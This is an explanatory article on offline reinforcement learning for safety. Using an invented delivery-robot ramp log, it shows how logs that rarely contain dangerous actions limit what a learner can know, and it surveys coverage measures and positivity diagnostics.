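# Learning safe behavior from logs that rarely contain the dangerous situations

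## What does a log without accidents show?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions in sequence. A program observes a situation, picks an action and receives a score for the result, and the situation changes. Over many rounds, the program searches for a rule that earns a high total score, usually by trial and error. When a bad trial could injure someone or wreck a machine, engineers often prefer to train on existing records, such as hospital files, driving logs or the histories of robots that people steered. This is offline training (also called offline or batch reinforcement learning). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines it as learning from a fixed dataset produced by an existing decision rule, with no further interaction with the environment. The program therefore can't try an action that is missing from the records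 to find out what it does.

This restriction is a particular problem for safety. The people and machines whose decisions fill the records were mostly trying to avoid accidents and usually succeeded, so the records contain the least data on the choices that a safe system most needs to get right. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when doctors withhold a treatment from the patients it might harm. They describe such data as violating a condition called positivity, or overlap.

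### A delivery robot on a ramp

The definitions below use an invented example, in which a delivery robot crosses dry and wet ramps, either fast or slow. Its log records 10,000 crossings, 9,000 dry and 1,000 wet. The robot went fast on half of the dry crossings. On wet ramps, it went fast ten times in version A of the log and never in version B, where its controller forbids it. The reward is 0.01 for a fast crossing, because it saves time, and 0 for a slow one. A fall subtracts 1 from the reward. Going fast on a wet ramp causes a fall 5% of the time, and nothing else causes falls. The learning program is given the log but not the cause or probability of falls.

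| Ramp and speed | Crossings, version A | Crossings, version B | True chance of a fall | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, fast | 4,500 | 4,500 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Dry, slow | 4,500 | 4,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Wet, fast | 10 | 0 | 5% | −0.04 |
| Wet, slow | 990 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The −0.04 is 0.01 − 0.05 × 1. The best rule is therefore fast on dry ramps and slow on wet ones.

### The terms

A state, *s*, is what the program can observe at the moment of choice, and an action, *a*, is what it may do there. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, offers a robot's sensor readings and a patient's vital signs as examples of states, with a motor command and a treatment as the matching actions. On the ramp *s* is dry or wet and *a* is fast or slow. The reward *r*(*s*, *a*) is the score. A policy is a rule for choosing, written π(*a* | *s*): the probability of taking action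 *a* in state *s*. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect,

V(π) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each ramp crossing stands alone, so there the value is just the average score per crossing.

Work on safety usually adds a separate signal for harm, called the cost. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets *c*(*s*) to 1 in states that break a safety constraint and to 0 in all others. It totals cost the same way as reward, C(π) = E[*c*₀ + γ*c*₁ + γ²*c*₂ + …], and looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose total cost is zero. A looser version, which *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility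 Guidance* (2026) describes as the common one, allows an expected cost up to some limit κ. The ramp example shows why one would keep the two signals separate. If the robot went fast everywhere, over another 10,000 crossings like those in the log it would earn 100 and lose about 50 to some 50 falls, for a net reward of about 50. In version B it earned 45 without falling, so reward alone would favor going fast everywhere despite the falls.

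Two policies are in play in any offline problem. The behavior policy, here β(*a* | *s*), chose the actions in the log; it may be a program, a person or a mixture of many people. The target policy π is the one somebody wants to judge or deploy. The propensity of an action is β(*a* | *s*), the probability that the behavior policy takes it in that state. For going fast the propensity is 0.5 on dry ramps, and on wet ramps it is 0.01 in version A and 0 in version B. Dividing one policy by the other gives the importance weight,

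*w*(*s*, *a*) = π(*a* | *s*) / β(*a* | *s*).

Multiplying each recorded reward by its weight and averaging over the log gives an estimate of what the target policy would have earned. For the policy that always goes fast, a fast crossing on a dry ramp has weight 2. A fast crossing on a wet ramp in version A has weight 100, so each of the ten recorded crossings counts as a hundred. In version B, calculating the weight for a fast crossing on a wet ramp requires dividing by zero.

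The support of the log is the set of state-action pairs that the process behind it produces with positive probability. The support contains all four pairs in the table in version A and three of them in version B. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* points out that a combination can be missing from the data by chance and still belong to the support.

Overlap ties the two policies together. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, who call the condition full support, require

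β(*a* | *s*) > 0 wherever π(*a* | *s*) > 0.

Overlap requires the behavior policy to have sometimes taken any action that the target policy might take in the same situation. Epidemiologists usually require more, because they typically compare what would happen if everyone got the treatment with what would happen if nobody did. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, therefore require every action to have a probability of at least some ε > 0 in every group that occurs in the population. The weaker condition is enough for judging a single policy, and under it, overlap depends on both the policy and the log. For example, version B of the ramp log has overlap for a robot that slows down on wet ramps but not for one that doesn't.

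### Three gaps

The simplest gap is an action that nobody took in a state the log does contain, such as going fast on a wet ramp in version B. The log has a thousand wet crossings, but none at high speed, so they don't show what would happen. Sachdeva and colleagues call such pairs of state and action blind spots. They are hard to avoid because a policy that improves on the log has to act differently from it somewhere. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a widely used tutorial, describes the field as answering counterfactual queries, which are questions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

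Some states never appear in the log, such as when the robot meets an icy ramp, or goes fast on a wet one and ends up sliding sideways. No record begins from these states, so there is no propensity to estimate and nothing to compare. Tasks with many steps make this worse, because one unfamiliar action can lead to an unfamiliar state in which every further action is unfamiliar too. Theorists therefore compare how often the target policy would visit each state-action pair, *d*π(*s*, *a*), with how often that pair appears in the log, μ(*s*, *a*). The largest value of *d*π(*s*, *a*) / μ(*s*, *a*) is called the concentrability coefficient. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, uses a finite coefficient as the basic statement that a log covers a policy. Steier notes that when the coefficient is infinite, no amount of data guarantees an improvement without further assumptions.

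The remaining gap is easy to overlook because the formal condition holds. A pair can be in the support and in the log but appear too rarely to reveal its risk. Version A has ten fast crossings on wet ramps. Each has a 95% chance of ending well, so the chance that all ten do, leaving no falls in the log, is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A learner that relies on averages would then compute 0.01 for fast and 0 for slow, and choose fast. Over the next thousand wet ramps, the robot would fall about fifty times.

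In the other 40% of cases, the log contains at least one fall, the average for fast drops to −0.09 or lower, and the learner correctly chooses slow. Over many imagined logs, the estimates for fast average −0.04, the true value, so the method is unbiased. Most logs still lead the learner to choose fast, because nearly all the harm comes from a rare, large loss that most small samples miss. The robot would have had to go fast on 59 wet ramps, falling about three times on average, to bring the chance of a fall-free log below 5%.

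### Could not happen, or did not happen

When overlap fails, it matters whether the violation is structural or practical. It is structural if the action could not occur in that group, and practical if the action was possible but happened to be rare or absent in the sample. *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) covers both with the phrase "rarely or never". Version B of the ramp log has a structural violation, because the controller does not allow going fast on wet ramps. Version A has a practical one, because going fast has a small positive propensity and the log contains ten such crossings.

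The average outcome under an action is the sum of each group's average outcome under that action, weighted by the group's size. If nobody in a group could take the action, that group's average is undefined, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help. A million more crossings under the same controller would not include one fast crossing on a wet ramp. Zivich and colleagues call this a failure of identifiability. They call a practical violation a failure of estimability, meaning that the data-generating process can produce the needed cases, but the sample is too small or too finely divided to include enough of them. More data helps with this second problem, at least in principle.

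An empty cell in a table can mean that an event is impossible or only that it is rare. Zivich and colleagues construct a table of patients in which one group has fifteen members, all of whom took the action under study. Members of this group may be unable to go without it, or each may have a 1% chance of going without it, in which case all fifteen would still take it about 86% of the time. The ramp log is ambiguous in the same way to anyone who has not read the controller's code, since a robot that went fast on one wet ramp in a thousand would still produce a log like version B 37% of the time.

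Judging whether cases are missing by chance or because they are impossible requires knowledge of how the data came about. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) argue in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* that only domain knowledge can settle the question, and their own example shows how informal the judgment is. Among students who had experienced violence as children, they found a group of 57, defined by the parents' education, in which only 2% were highly religious. They attributed the shortage to chance, reasoning that parents' education does not make strong religious involvement impossible.

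Doctors do not knowingly give penicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy, but hospitals make mistakes, so the propensity is not quite zero. Zivich and colleagues still count this borderline case as a structural violation. The same could be true of many safety records, where the only instances of a forbidden action are errors.

### Why careful operators leave such logs

The gaps in a log are troubling mainly because they are not random. The operator's sense of danger helps set the propensity. In medicine, explicit rules create some of these gaps. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025) notes that current guidelines generally exclude stroke patients from clot-dissolving drugs after 24 hours, so a hospital registry contains almost no evidence about what the drugs do to patients who arrive later.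 Doctors' less formal judgments about how ill a patient is and what else is wrong also create gaps. According to *Incremental Propensity Score Interventions*, a primer for drug safety researchers, some patients may almost always receive a treatment while others never do.

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs at Waymo, the self-driving car company, for unusual and demanding scenes such as debris on the road or another car cutting in. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly three in ten of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. Collisions must be rarer than these difficult scenes, and *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes both collisions and near-misses as "exceedingly sparse" in real logs. A new policy that drives differently from the log therefore has few examples of danger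 to learn from, although this does not prove that the missing events are the ones it would cause.

People also intervene to prevent robot accidents, which is sensible but removes the most informative seconds from the log. Xue and colleagues describe collection runs in which someone halts the robot as it nears an obstacle. The last recorded state is then safe, although the robot's momentum might have carried it into the obstacle without the intervention (states from which no action can prevent harm are discussed later). A safety driver who grabs the wheel has a similar effect. The log records the driver's action and its good outcome, but not the action the machine was about to take in that state.

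Interventions and cautious choices can also make a log misleading when it omits what guided them. Suppose an operator had allowed fast crossings only on ramps that looked barely damp, but the log recorded these ramps only as "wet". The ten fast crossings in version A would then understate the danger on an ordinary wet ramp, and collecting more of them would not correct this. The example assumes that the log records everything that guided the choice of speed, but real logs often do not.

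Failures are common in some robot logs, however. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), which was built to capture failures, presents 124,354 recorded robot runs across 85 object-handling tasks, and 85,969 of them (69%) are failures. A fumbled grasp presumably does little enough harm that thousands can be recorded, unlike a collision with a pedestrian. Algorithms also differ in how many unsafe examples they assume. The 2026 formulation with the cost limit κ assumes a log with both safe and unsafe runs, and many methods estimate cost from plentiful unsafe examples. Xue and colleagues start from a log with no unsafe examples, supplemented by at most a hundred unsafe steps from elsewhere, and warn that existing methods often treat everything in such a log as equally safe.

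## What can no method learn from the log alone?

In version B of the ramp log, the robot never goes fast on a wet ramp, so the log would be the same in any two worlds that differ only in what would happen if it did. Comparing two such worlds is enough to prove a limit on what any method can learn from the log, however long the log is.

### Two worlds, one log

In the grip world, going fast on a wet ramp never causes a fall, and each fast crossing scores 0.01. In the slip world, it always causes a fall and scores 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. The worlds are otherwise identical, including the controller that forbids going fast on wet ramps. Any given log is therefore equally likely in both worlds. A learning algorithm receives only the log, so it behaves the same way in both.

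Let *p* be the probability that the resulting policy goes fast on a wet ramp. The policy's regret is the amount by which its average score falls short of the best possible. In the slip world, the best choice is slow, which scores 0. The learner averages −0.99*p*, so its regret is 0.99*p*. In the grip world, the best choice is fast, which scores 0.01. The learner averages 0.01*p*, so its regret is 0.01(1 − *p*). Lowering *p* reduces regret in the slip world and raises it in the grip world. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal:

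0.99*p* = 0.01(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.01 and a regret of 0.0099.

Every algorithm therefore has a regret of at least 0.0099 per wet crossing in at least one of the two worlds. A longer log under the same controller does not lower this bound, because the bound does not depend on the log's length. The log cannot distinguish the two worlds. This is a problem of identification, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes as whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would look the same.

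The proof does not depend on the unrealistic case in which a fast robot falls on every wet ramp. Suppose engineers could rule out any fall rate above *f*. The worst-case regret is then 0.01 × (1 − 0.01/*f*), which is 0.009 if *f* is 10% and 0.008 if *f* is 5%. It reaches zero only when *f* is 1%, the rate at which the time saved by going fast exactly offsets the harm from falls. To be sure that going fast is worthwhile, engineers would have to know from a source other than the log that the fall rate is below 1%.

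A program trained on version B will usually produce a prediction for the missing case anyway. Suppose it fits an additive model, where the score is a starting value plus an effect of speed plus an effect of wetness. The records average 0 for dry and slow, 0.01 for dry and fast, and 0 for wet and slow. The fitted effects are therefore 0.01 for speed and 0 for wetness, so the model predicts 0.01 for wet and fast, and the robot goes fast on every wet ramp. The model matches all three averages exactly, and testing it on a held-back part of the log would reveal no error either. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) calls the assumption behind this kind of extrapolation "strong and unverifiable". *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluating policies from logs, describes the resulting bias as potentially irreducible, because the data contain no information about rewards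 in cases the log does not cover.

The value *p* = 0.01 minimizes the worst-case regret, but it is a strange rule for a safety engineer to adopt, because in the slip world a robot that followed it would fall ten times per thousand wet ramps. An engineer who maximized the worst-case score would choose *p* = 0, because the worst-case score at any other value is −0.99*p*. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that maximizing score and minimizing regret are equivalent when the world is known but can lead to different policies when the learner must guard against several possible worlds. Minimizing regret can favor choosing at random, which spreads the possible loss across the worlds. They treat the choice of criterion as a matter of preference. If the robot must never fall, however, only *p* = 0 is acceptable in both worlds.

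### Bounds in place of an estimate

The log still gives some bounds on how a risky policy would perform. Khan and colleagues split a policy's value into a part from situations where the log has overlap and a part from situations where it does not. They estimate the first part from the records and, in the simplest version of their method, bound the second using only the lowest and highest possible outcomes.

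For a robot that goes fast everywhere, the overall fall rate is

0.9 × (fall rate on dry ramps) + 0.1 × (fall rate on wet ramps).

Version B contains 4,500 fast crossings on dry ramps and no falls, so the estimated fall rate on dry ramps is 0. The fall rate on wet ramps could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall fall rate therefore lies between 0 and 10%, ignoring sampling error on the dry ramps. The true rate is 0.5%, but the log contains no evidence that it is 0.5% rather than 9%. By the same calculation, the average score lies between −0.09 and 0.01. The robot averaged 0.0045 while recording version B, so we can't tell from the log whether going fast everywhere would be an improvement.

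These are worst-case bounds of the kind named after the economist Charles Manski. The fall rate is at the lower end of the interval in the grip world and at the upper end in the slip world, so no valid method can give a narrower interval from the log alone. The interval's width is the share of the target policy's choices that lack support, multiplied by the range of possible outcomes. A policy of going fast on only one wet ramp in ten would narrow the interval for the overall fall rate to between 0 and 1%. Further assumptions, such as that risk changes gradually with conditions, can also narrow it, as discussed later.

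### When the event is possible but rare

Most version A logs contain ten fast crossings on wet ramps and no falls. Such a record is some evidence of safety, and a short calculation gives its strength. If each crossing independently has a probability *f* of a fall, the chance of seeing none in ten is (1 − *f*)¹⁰. The usual one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *f*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.259.

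The ten crossings are therefore compatible with fall rates up to 25.9%, since any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. This bound is about five times the true rate of 5% and 26 times the 1% at which going fast stops being worthwhile. The crossings still lower the upper limit on the fall rate of going fast everywhere from 10% to about 2.6%, though the new limit holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

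The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for any number of trials *n*. Taking logarithms of (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. It gives 30% for ten trials, a little high because *f* is not small, but it is accurate for larger samples. For the 4,500 fast crossings on dry ramps, the upper bound is about 0.07%. For the 1,000 slow crossings on wet ramps in version B, it is 0.3%, so the log shows that even the safe choice has a small risk at most, but not that it has none. These figures assume that the trials are independent and alike, which would not hold if the operator had gone fast only on dry ramps that looked damp or wet ramps that looked nearly dry.

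One fall in ten crossings would not settle whether to go slow, because the 95% lower bound on the fall rate would be 0.5%, still below the break-even rate of 1%. Two falls would push the lower bound above 1%, but only about 9% of version A logs contain two or more. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether the learner goes fast or slow by default. A learner that goes fast unless the log demonstrates harm would go fast on about 91% of these logs. One that needs evidence of safety before going fast would always go slow, because it would take about 300 crossings without a fall to establish a fall rate below 1%.

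Driving involves much smaller probabilities. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) cites a figure of about 100 million miles per fatal crash for human drivers. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need about 300 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. If nobody had died in the 6.4 million miles of Waymo logs that Xu and colleagues searched, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate would still be about 47 times the human rate.

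### The curse of rarity

Rare events also make training harder. A neural network learns by following a gradient, which indicates how to change each of its parameters to improve its average score. The training program estimates the gradient by averaging over a sample of situations. If only a few of those situations are relevant to safety, the rest add noise to the estimate and very little information about how to act safely.

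Liu and Feng formalize this by dividing all situations into critical ones, which make up a fraction ρ of the total, and normal ones, whose contributions to the gradient average out to zero. They compare the ordinary estimate, which averages the gradient over every situation in the sample, with one that sets the contribution of each normal situation to zero. Both are right on average, but Liu and Feng prove that the ordinary estimate has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the other, or at least a million times if one situation in a million is critical.

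The factor 1/ρ depends on the assumption that the size of the squared gradient is the same whether or not a situation is critical. Normal driving must therefore produce gradients that are as large as those from emergencies but cancel out. Liu and Feng defend this assumption by noting that networks start from random parameters, so early gradients contain noise unrelated to the kind of situation. This argument is less convincing later in training, when a network that drives well in ordinary traffic may have little left to correct there. If normal situations produce no gradient at all, the two estimates are identical and the ratio of their variances is 1.

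A weaker version of the result survives without the assumption. Let *m* be the true gradient for one parameter. Only critical situations contribute to *m*, so their average gradient must be *m*/ρ. The average squared gradient over all situations is then at least ρ × (*m*/ρ)² = *m*²/ρ. Subtracting *m*² gives the variance for a single situation, and therefore

variance / *m*² ≥ 1/ρ − 1.

The noise therefore grows relative to the signal as the event becomes rarer, whatever normal situations contribute. Accuracy depends mostly on the number of critical events in the sample, *n*ρ, and the total number of records matters little beyond its effect on that number. In version A, for example, 10,000 records include ten fast crossings on wet ramps, which at a 5% risk produce half a fall on average. The standard error of the estimated rate of recorded falls is then about 1.4 times the rate itself.

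Liu and Feng's alternative estimate works only if someone can identify the critical situations and the log contains some of them. As ρ falls to zero, 1/ρ grows without limit, and the problem becomes the one in version B.

### Measuring how well a log covers a policy

So far the gap has been a single cell in a table, but in a task with many steps, a policy may depart from the log in many places and to different degrees. The concentrability coefficient from the previous section summarizes these departures in one number, the largest ratio between how often a policy π visits a state-action pair and how often the log contains it, written *C*π. The coefficient for a set of policies is the largest *C*π in the set. Theorists call a finite value for one chosen policy single-policy coverage, and a finite value for the whole set all-policy coverage.

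In the ramp example, the coefficients are easy to compute because the robot's speed does not affect which ramps it encounters. In version A, fast crossings of wet ramps make up 0.1% of the log but would make up 10% of the crossings of a robot that always goes fast, so the ratio is 100.

| Policy | Coefficient, version A | Coefficient, version B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow everywhere | 2 | 2 |
| Fast on dry ramps, slow on wet ramps | 2 | 2 |
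| Fast everywhere | 100 | Infinite |
| All policies together | 100 | Infinite |

In the guarantees that Jiang and Xie survey, the error in estimating a policy's value is at most proportional to √(*C*π/*n*), where *n* is the number of records, so the number of records needed to guarantee a given accuracy is proportional to *C*π. In version A, judging the policy that always goes fast would take 50 times as many records as judging the best policy. Steier summarizes most published guarantees as a product of factors for coverage, the complexity of the problem, its length and the required accuracy. The coverage factor is 1 for a learner that can explore for itself.

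Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, use a pair of worlds to explain why the coefficient matters when there are few states. The state where the ratio is largest has a reward of +1 in one world and −1 in the other, and all other rewards are zero. Telling the worlds apart requires a record from that state, and it takes at least *C*π records on average to get one. If the coefficient is infinite, the log never contains such a record, as in version B.

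Whether a learner needs coverage of one policy or of all of them depends on how it chooses. Jiang and Xie explain that a learner that picks the highest estimated value needs all-policy coverage, because it may otherwise pick a poorly recorded option whose value it happens to overestimate. This is how the learner in version A comes to prefer going fast. Pessimistic methods, discussed later, can do about as well as any single policy that the log covers well. All-policy coverage may also be unattainable. If each sequence of two-way choices leads to a different state, 20 steps produce 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. At least one path must then make up less than a millionth of the log, so the all-policy coefficient is at least a million, however the operators behave.

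The coefficient is a weak measure of danger because it is a maximum, which does not reflect how much harm is at stake. In version B, a policy that goes fast on one wet ramp in a thousand has an infinite coefficient, although its overall fall rate is at most 0.01%, apart from sampling error. The coefficient is also usually unknown, because computing it requires knowing where the policy's actions lead, and the log lacks that information for unfamiliar actions.

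### Why good coverage may not be enough

When there are too many states to treat separately, a finite coefficient does not guarantee that a learner can succeed with a manageable amount of data. A robot with a camera may never receive the same image twice, so it has to generalize from one state to another. A common way to do this is to choose from a class of candidate value functions, each of which assigns an expected total reward to every state-action pair. Theorists call the class realizable if it contains the true function. In ordinary prediction problems, a small realizable class makes learning easy.

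Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that offline training can require a very large log even when the log has good coverage and the function class contains the correct function. Their example has two actions and two candidate functions, and for every policy one of the two functions is correct. The all-policy coefficient is at most 16. Any algorithm still needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. With 10³⁰ possible states, it needs at least a constant times 10¹⁰ records.

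The example starts with a choice between a known option worth 3/8 and a gamble. The gamble leads to one of many intermediate states and from there to an end state that pays either 1 or 0. It pays off a quarter of the time in some worlds, where the known option is better, and half the time in others, where the gamble is better. The log also contains intermediate states that the gamble never reaches, which lead to different end states. Foster and colleagues chose the proportions so that the overall frequency of each end state is the same in every world. For instance, exactly one in eight of the recorded steps from intermediate states leads to the end state that pays 1.

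To find the value of the gamble, a learner must see which intermediate states it leads to and what happens from those same states. The log consists of separate steps instead of whole runs, and with enough intermediate states, the same one rarely appears twice. Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage, because irrelevant states obscure the relevant ones. This problem is different from a lack of dangerous examples, so adding dangerous situations to a log is not always enough to make their consequences learnable.

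Foster and colleagues also proved a result for data that real policies could have produced, which excludes unreachable states. For such data, the number of records must grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the coefficient or the effective length of the task. Jia and colleagues later extended the limit to complete recorded runs, showing that the number of runs needed to judge a given policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the coefficient grows only moderately.

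Complete runs do help under a stronger assumption. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, assume that the value function of every policy, not only the one under study, is a weighted sum of known features. With all-policy coverage and complete runs, the amount of data needed to find a nearly optimal policy no longer depends on the number of states. They leave open whether a computer could do the calculation efficiently. Their result is a reason to keep whole runs together when storing a log.

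Another common remedy is to assume Bellman completeness. Offline methods often improve a value function by repeatedly replacing it with the immediate reward plus the predicted value of the next state. Completeness requires that updating any function in the chosen class this way produces another function in that class. Jiang and Xie warn that enlarging the class can break this condition, so an engineer cannot guarantee it by switching to a bigger network. Newer methods still face this limit, which *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) cites as the reason that coverage and realizability are insufficient.

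### Acting safely and finding the edge of danger

A learner can still act well in version B despite these limits. The best policy, which is to cross dry ramps fast and wet ones slowly, has a coefficient of 2. A learner that considers only recorded actions will find this policy, because the log contains only slow crossings of wet ramps. Wang, Cui and Du (2022) point out more generally, in *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that a log with no information about inferior actions can still yield a nearly optimal policy, provided that it covers an optimal policy. A learner that explores for itself has to try the inferior actions to rule them out.

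Version B can lead to better decisions than version A, although it contains less information. Most version A logs mislead a learner that relies on averages. In version B, the same learner, restricted to recorded actions, never goes fast on a wet ramp. However, it cannot tell that its policy is the best. In the grip world, going slow on wet ramps would be safe but would waste 0.01 per crossing indefinitely.

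To cover a safe policy, a log must also cover the unusual states that the policy will reach. Wang and colleagues note that a log recorded by an optimal operator has the ideal coefficient of 1 even if some important states are extremely rare in it. They prove that if the operator and the best policy both visit a state with a probability of around ε, the learner may have an unavoidable error of around ε. Even a small ε can matter when a single mistake is very harmful.

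Finding where safe actions become dangerous requires data that the log lacks. Suppose the robot could choose any speed, but its controller capped the speed on wet ramps. If falls began only above the cap, the log would be the same whether they began just above it or at twice that speed. The robot could stay below the cap without information about where falls begin, but an engineer who wanted to raise the cap would need it, as would the designer of an alarm that warns when a robot pushed beyond the cap is about to fall.

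Data from far beyond the boundary would not locate it precisely either. If a robot fell on every run at top speed, we would know that top speed is dangerous, but not at what speed the danger begins. Just beyond the boundary, falls are rare, so the rule of three applies and each speed needs many trials. Liu and Feng argue that a learner needs to see how drivers avoided a crash as well as how they failed to, so the critical data for driving should include both near-misses and crashes, which careful operators try to avoid.

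## How can one find where the log lacks support?

A four-cell table is enough to show the gap in the ramp log. But real logs may record hundreds of features of each situation, and a table with a cell for every combination would be mostly empty. Epidemiologists have developed other checks for such data, called positivity diagnostics. Most begin by estimating propensities, because human operators do not write down the probabilities behind their choices.

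### Propensities and weights

Analysts usually start by plotting propensities. They fit a model, often a logistic regression, that predicts the action from the recorded situation, and use it to calculate a propensity for every record. They then draw one histogram of the propensities for records in which the operator took the action and another for the rest. Where one histogram is tall and the other nearly empty, the log offers little basis for comparison. In version A, the propensity of going fast is 0.01 on wet ramps. Crossings with that propensity make up 990 of the 5,490 slow crossings (18%) but only 10 of the 4,510 fast ones (0.2%).

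The graph is reliable only if the model used to estimate the propensities is. If the model left out wetness, every crossing would have a propensity of 0.451 and the two histograms would be identical. Even a good graph does not show what the records with extreme propensities have in common. Porter (2011), in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, adds that such a graph does not measure how much the lack of support distorts the final estimate.

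Analysts also look at the largest importance weight. For the policy that always goes fast, this is 100 in version A, a clear sign of weak support. In version B it is only 2, because the crossings that would have had an enormous weight are not in the log. Porter describes the same problem in medical data, where the variance of an estimate can shrink while its bias grows rapidly as the number of treated people in a group falls from a few to none.

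The average weight is more informative in this case. When overlap holds, the weights should average about 1, since they only redistribute the records to match the target policy. They average 1 in version A and 0.9 in version B, and the missing 0.1 is the share of the target policy's choices that lack support. *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively* (Hofstede, 2026), a master's thesis on these checks, describes a version of this average as the most commonly reported one. The average reveals only fairly large gaps. Chance moves it by about 0.01 in version B, so a gap affecting half a percent of crossings would not stand out. Many analysts rescale their weights to average exactly 1, and the average then can't reveal a gap of any size.

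### Effective sample size

The effective sample size condenses the weights into a single number:

ESS = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

The effective sample size equals the number of records if all the weights are equal, and it falls as a few records come to dominate the estimate. For the always-fast policy in version A, the weights sum to 4,500 × 2 + 10 × 100 = 10,000 and their squares to 4,500 × 4 + 10 × 10,000 = 118,000, so the effective sample size is 10,000² / 118,000, or about 847. Nearly all of the fast crossings behind this figure were on dry ramps, and the same formula gives only 10 for wet ramps alone.

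The overall number also changes strangely when the log contains fewer fast crossings on wet ramps and the analyst estimates the propensities from the log, as the table shows.

| Fast crossings on wet ramps | Largest weight | Average weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 847 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 98 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 4,500 |

The log with no evidence about the dangerous choice has the highest effective sample size. Hofstede reaches the same conclusion with an example in which treated and untreated people share no characteristics, and recommends separate checks for severe violations.

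Hofstede also objects that the usual formula assumes outcomes vary equally in all situations. The thesis proposes a "targeted" effective sample size, which is the number of records multiplied by a ratio of two variances. The numerator is the variance a simple average would have if the target policy had collected the data, and the denominator is the variance of the weighted estimate from the actual log.

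On the ramp the difference is large. A robot that always went fast would fall on 0.5% of crossings, so the variance for a single crossing would be about 0.005. In the log, only 0.005% of records are falls from going fast on a wet ramp, but each has a weight of 100, which gives a variance of 0.00005 × 100² = 0.5. The targeted effective sample size for the fall rate is therefore 10,000 × 0.005 / 0.5, or about 100. This means the 10,000 recorded crossings estimate the fall rate about as precisely as 100 crossings by the always-fast robot would, ten of them on wet ramps. However, this calculation uses the true fall rate, which is unknown in practice. If the variances are estimated from the log instead, both are zero in the 60% of version A logs that contain no falls, and the ratio is undefined.

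Effective sample size shrinks quickly when a task has many steps, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of sepsis treatment with 3,855 patients in which the effective sample size for the learned policy was a few dozen. Occasional disagreement between doctors and a policy can produce such a figure. If doctors had followed the policy's advice 80% of the time at each of 20 decisions, only 0.8²⁰ of the 3,855 patients, or about 44, would have received the recommended treatment throughout.

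### Simulating the log

A lack of overlap can bias an estimate, and Wang, Petersen and colleagues (2006), in *Diagnosing Bias in the Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighted Estimator*, proposed a way to measure by how much. Their method is a parametric bootstrap, which creates an artificial world where the right answer is known:

1. Fit a model of the propensities and a model of the outcomes to the log. Treat both as the truth, and use them to calculate the value of the target policy.
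2. Generate many artificial logs of the original length. Draw the situations from the real log, the actions from the propensity model and the outcomes from the outcome model.
3. Apply the estimator to each artificial log. The average result, minus the value from step 1, is the estimated bias.

Petersen and colleagues later explored the method on simulated data. Porter, a co-author, treats the estimated bias as a warning sign if it is at least as large as the standard error of the effect estimate, or if correcting for it would change the conclusion. In one of Porter's tests, the true effect was 1 and the propensities ranged from 0.001 to 1. Over 250 samples of 1,000 records, the weighted estimate was too high by 0.54 on average. In the ten samples on which Porter ran the bootstrap, the estimated bias averaged 0.42 and exceeded the standard error every time. Leaving an important variable out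 of the propensity model cut the estimated bias to 0.13, because the data simulated by the bootstrap then had better overlap than the original data.

The bootstrap is less helpful on the ramp. When a version A log contains no falls, the outcome model fitted to it predicts none, so the artificial logs contain none either and the estimated bias is practically zero. This bias estimate is correct, since the weighted estimate is unbiased, but it does not show that the log missed falls.

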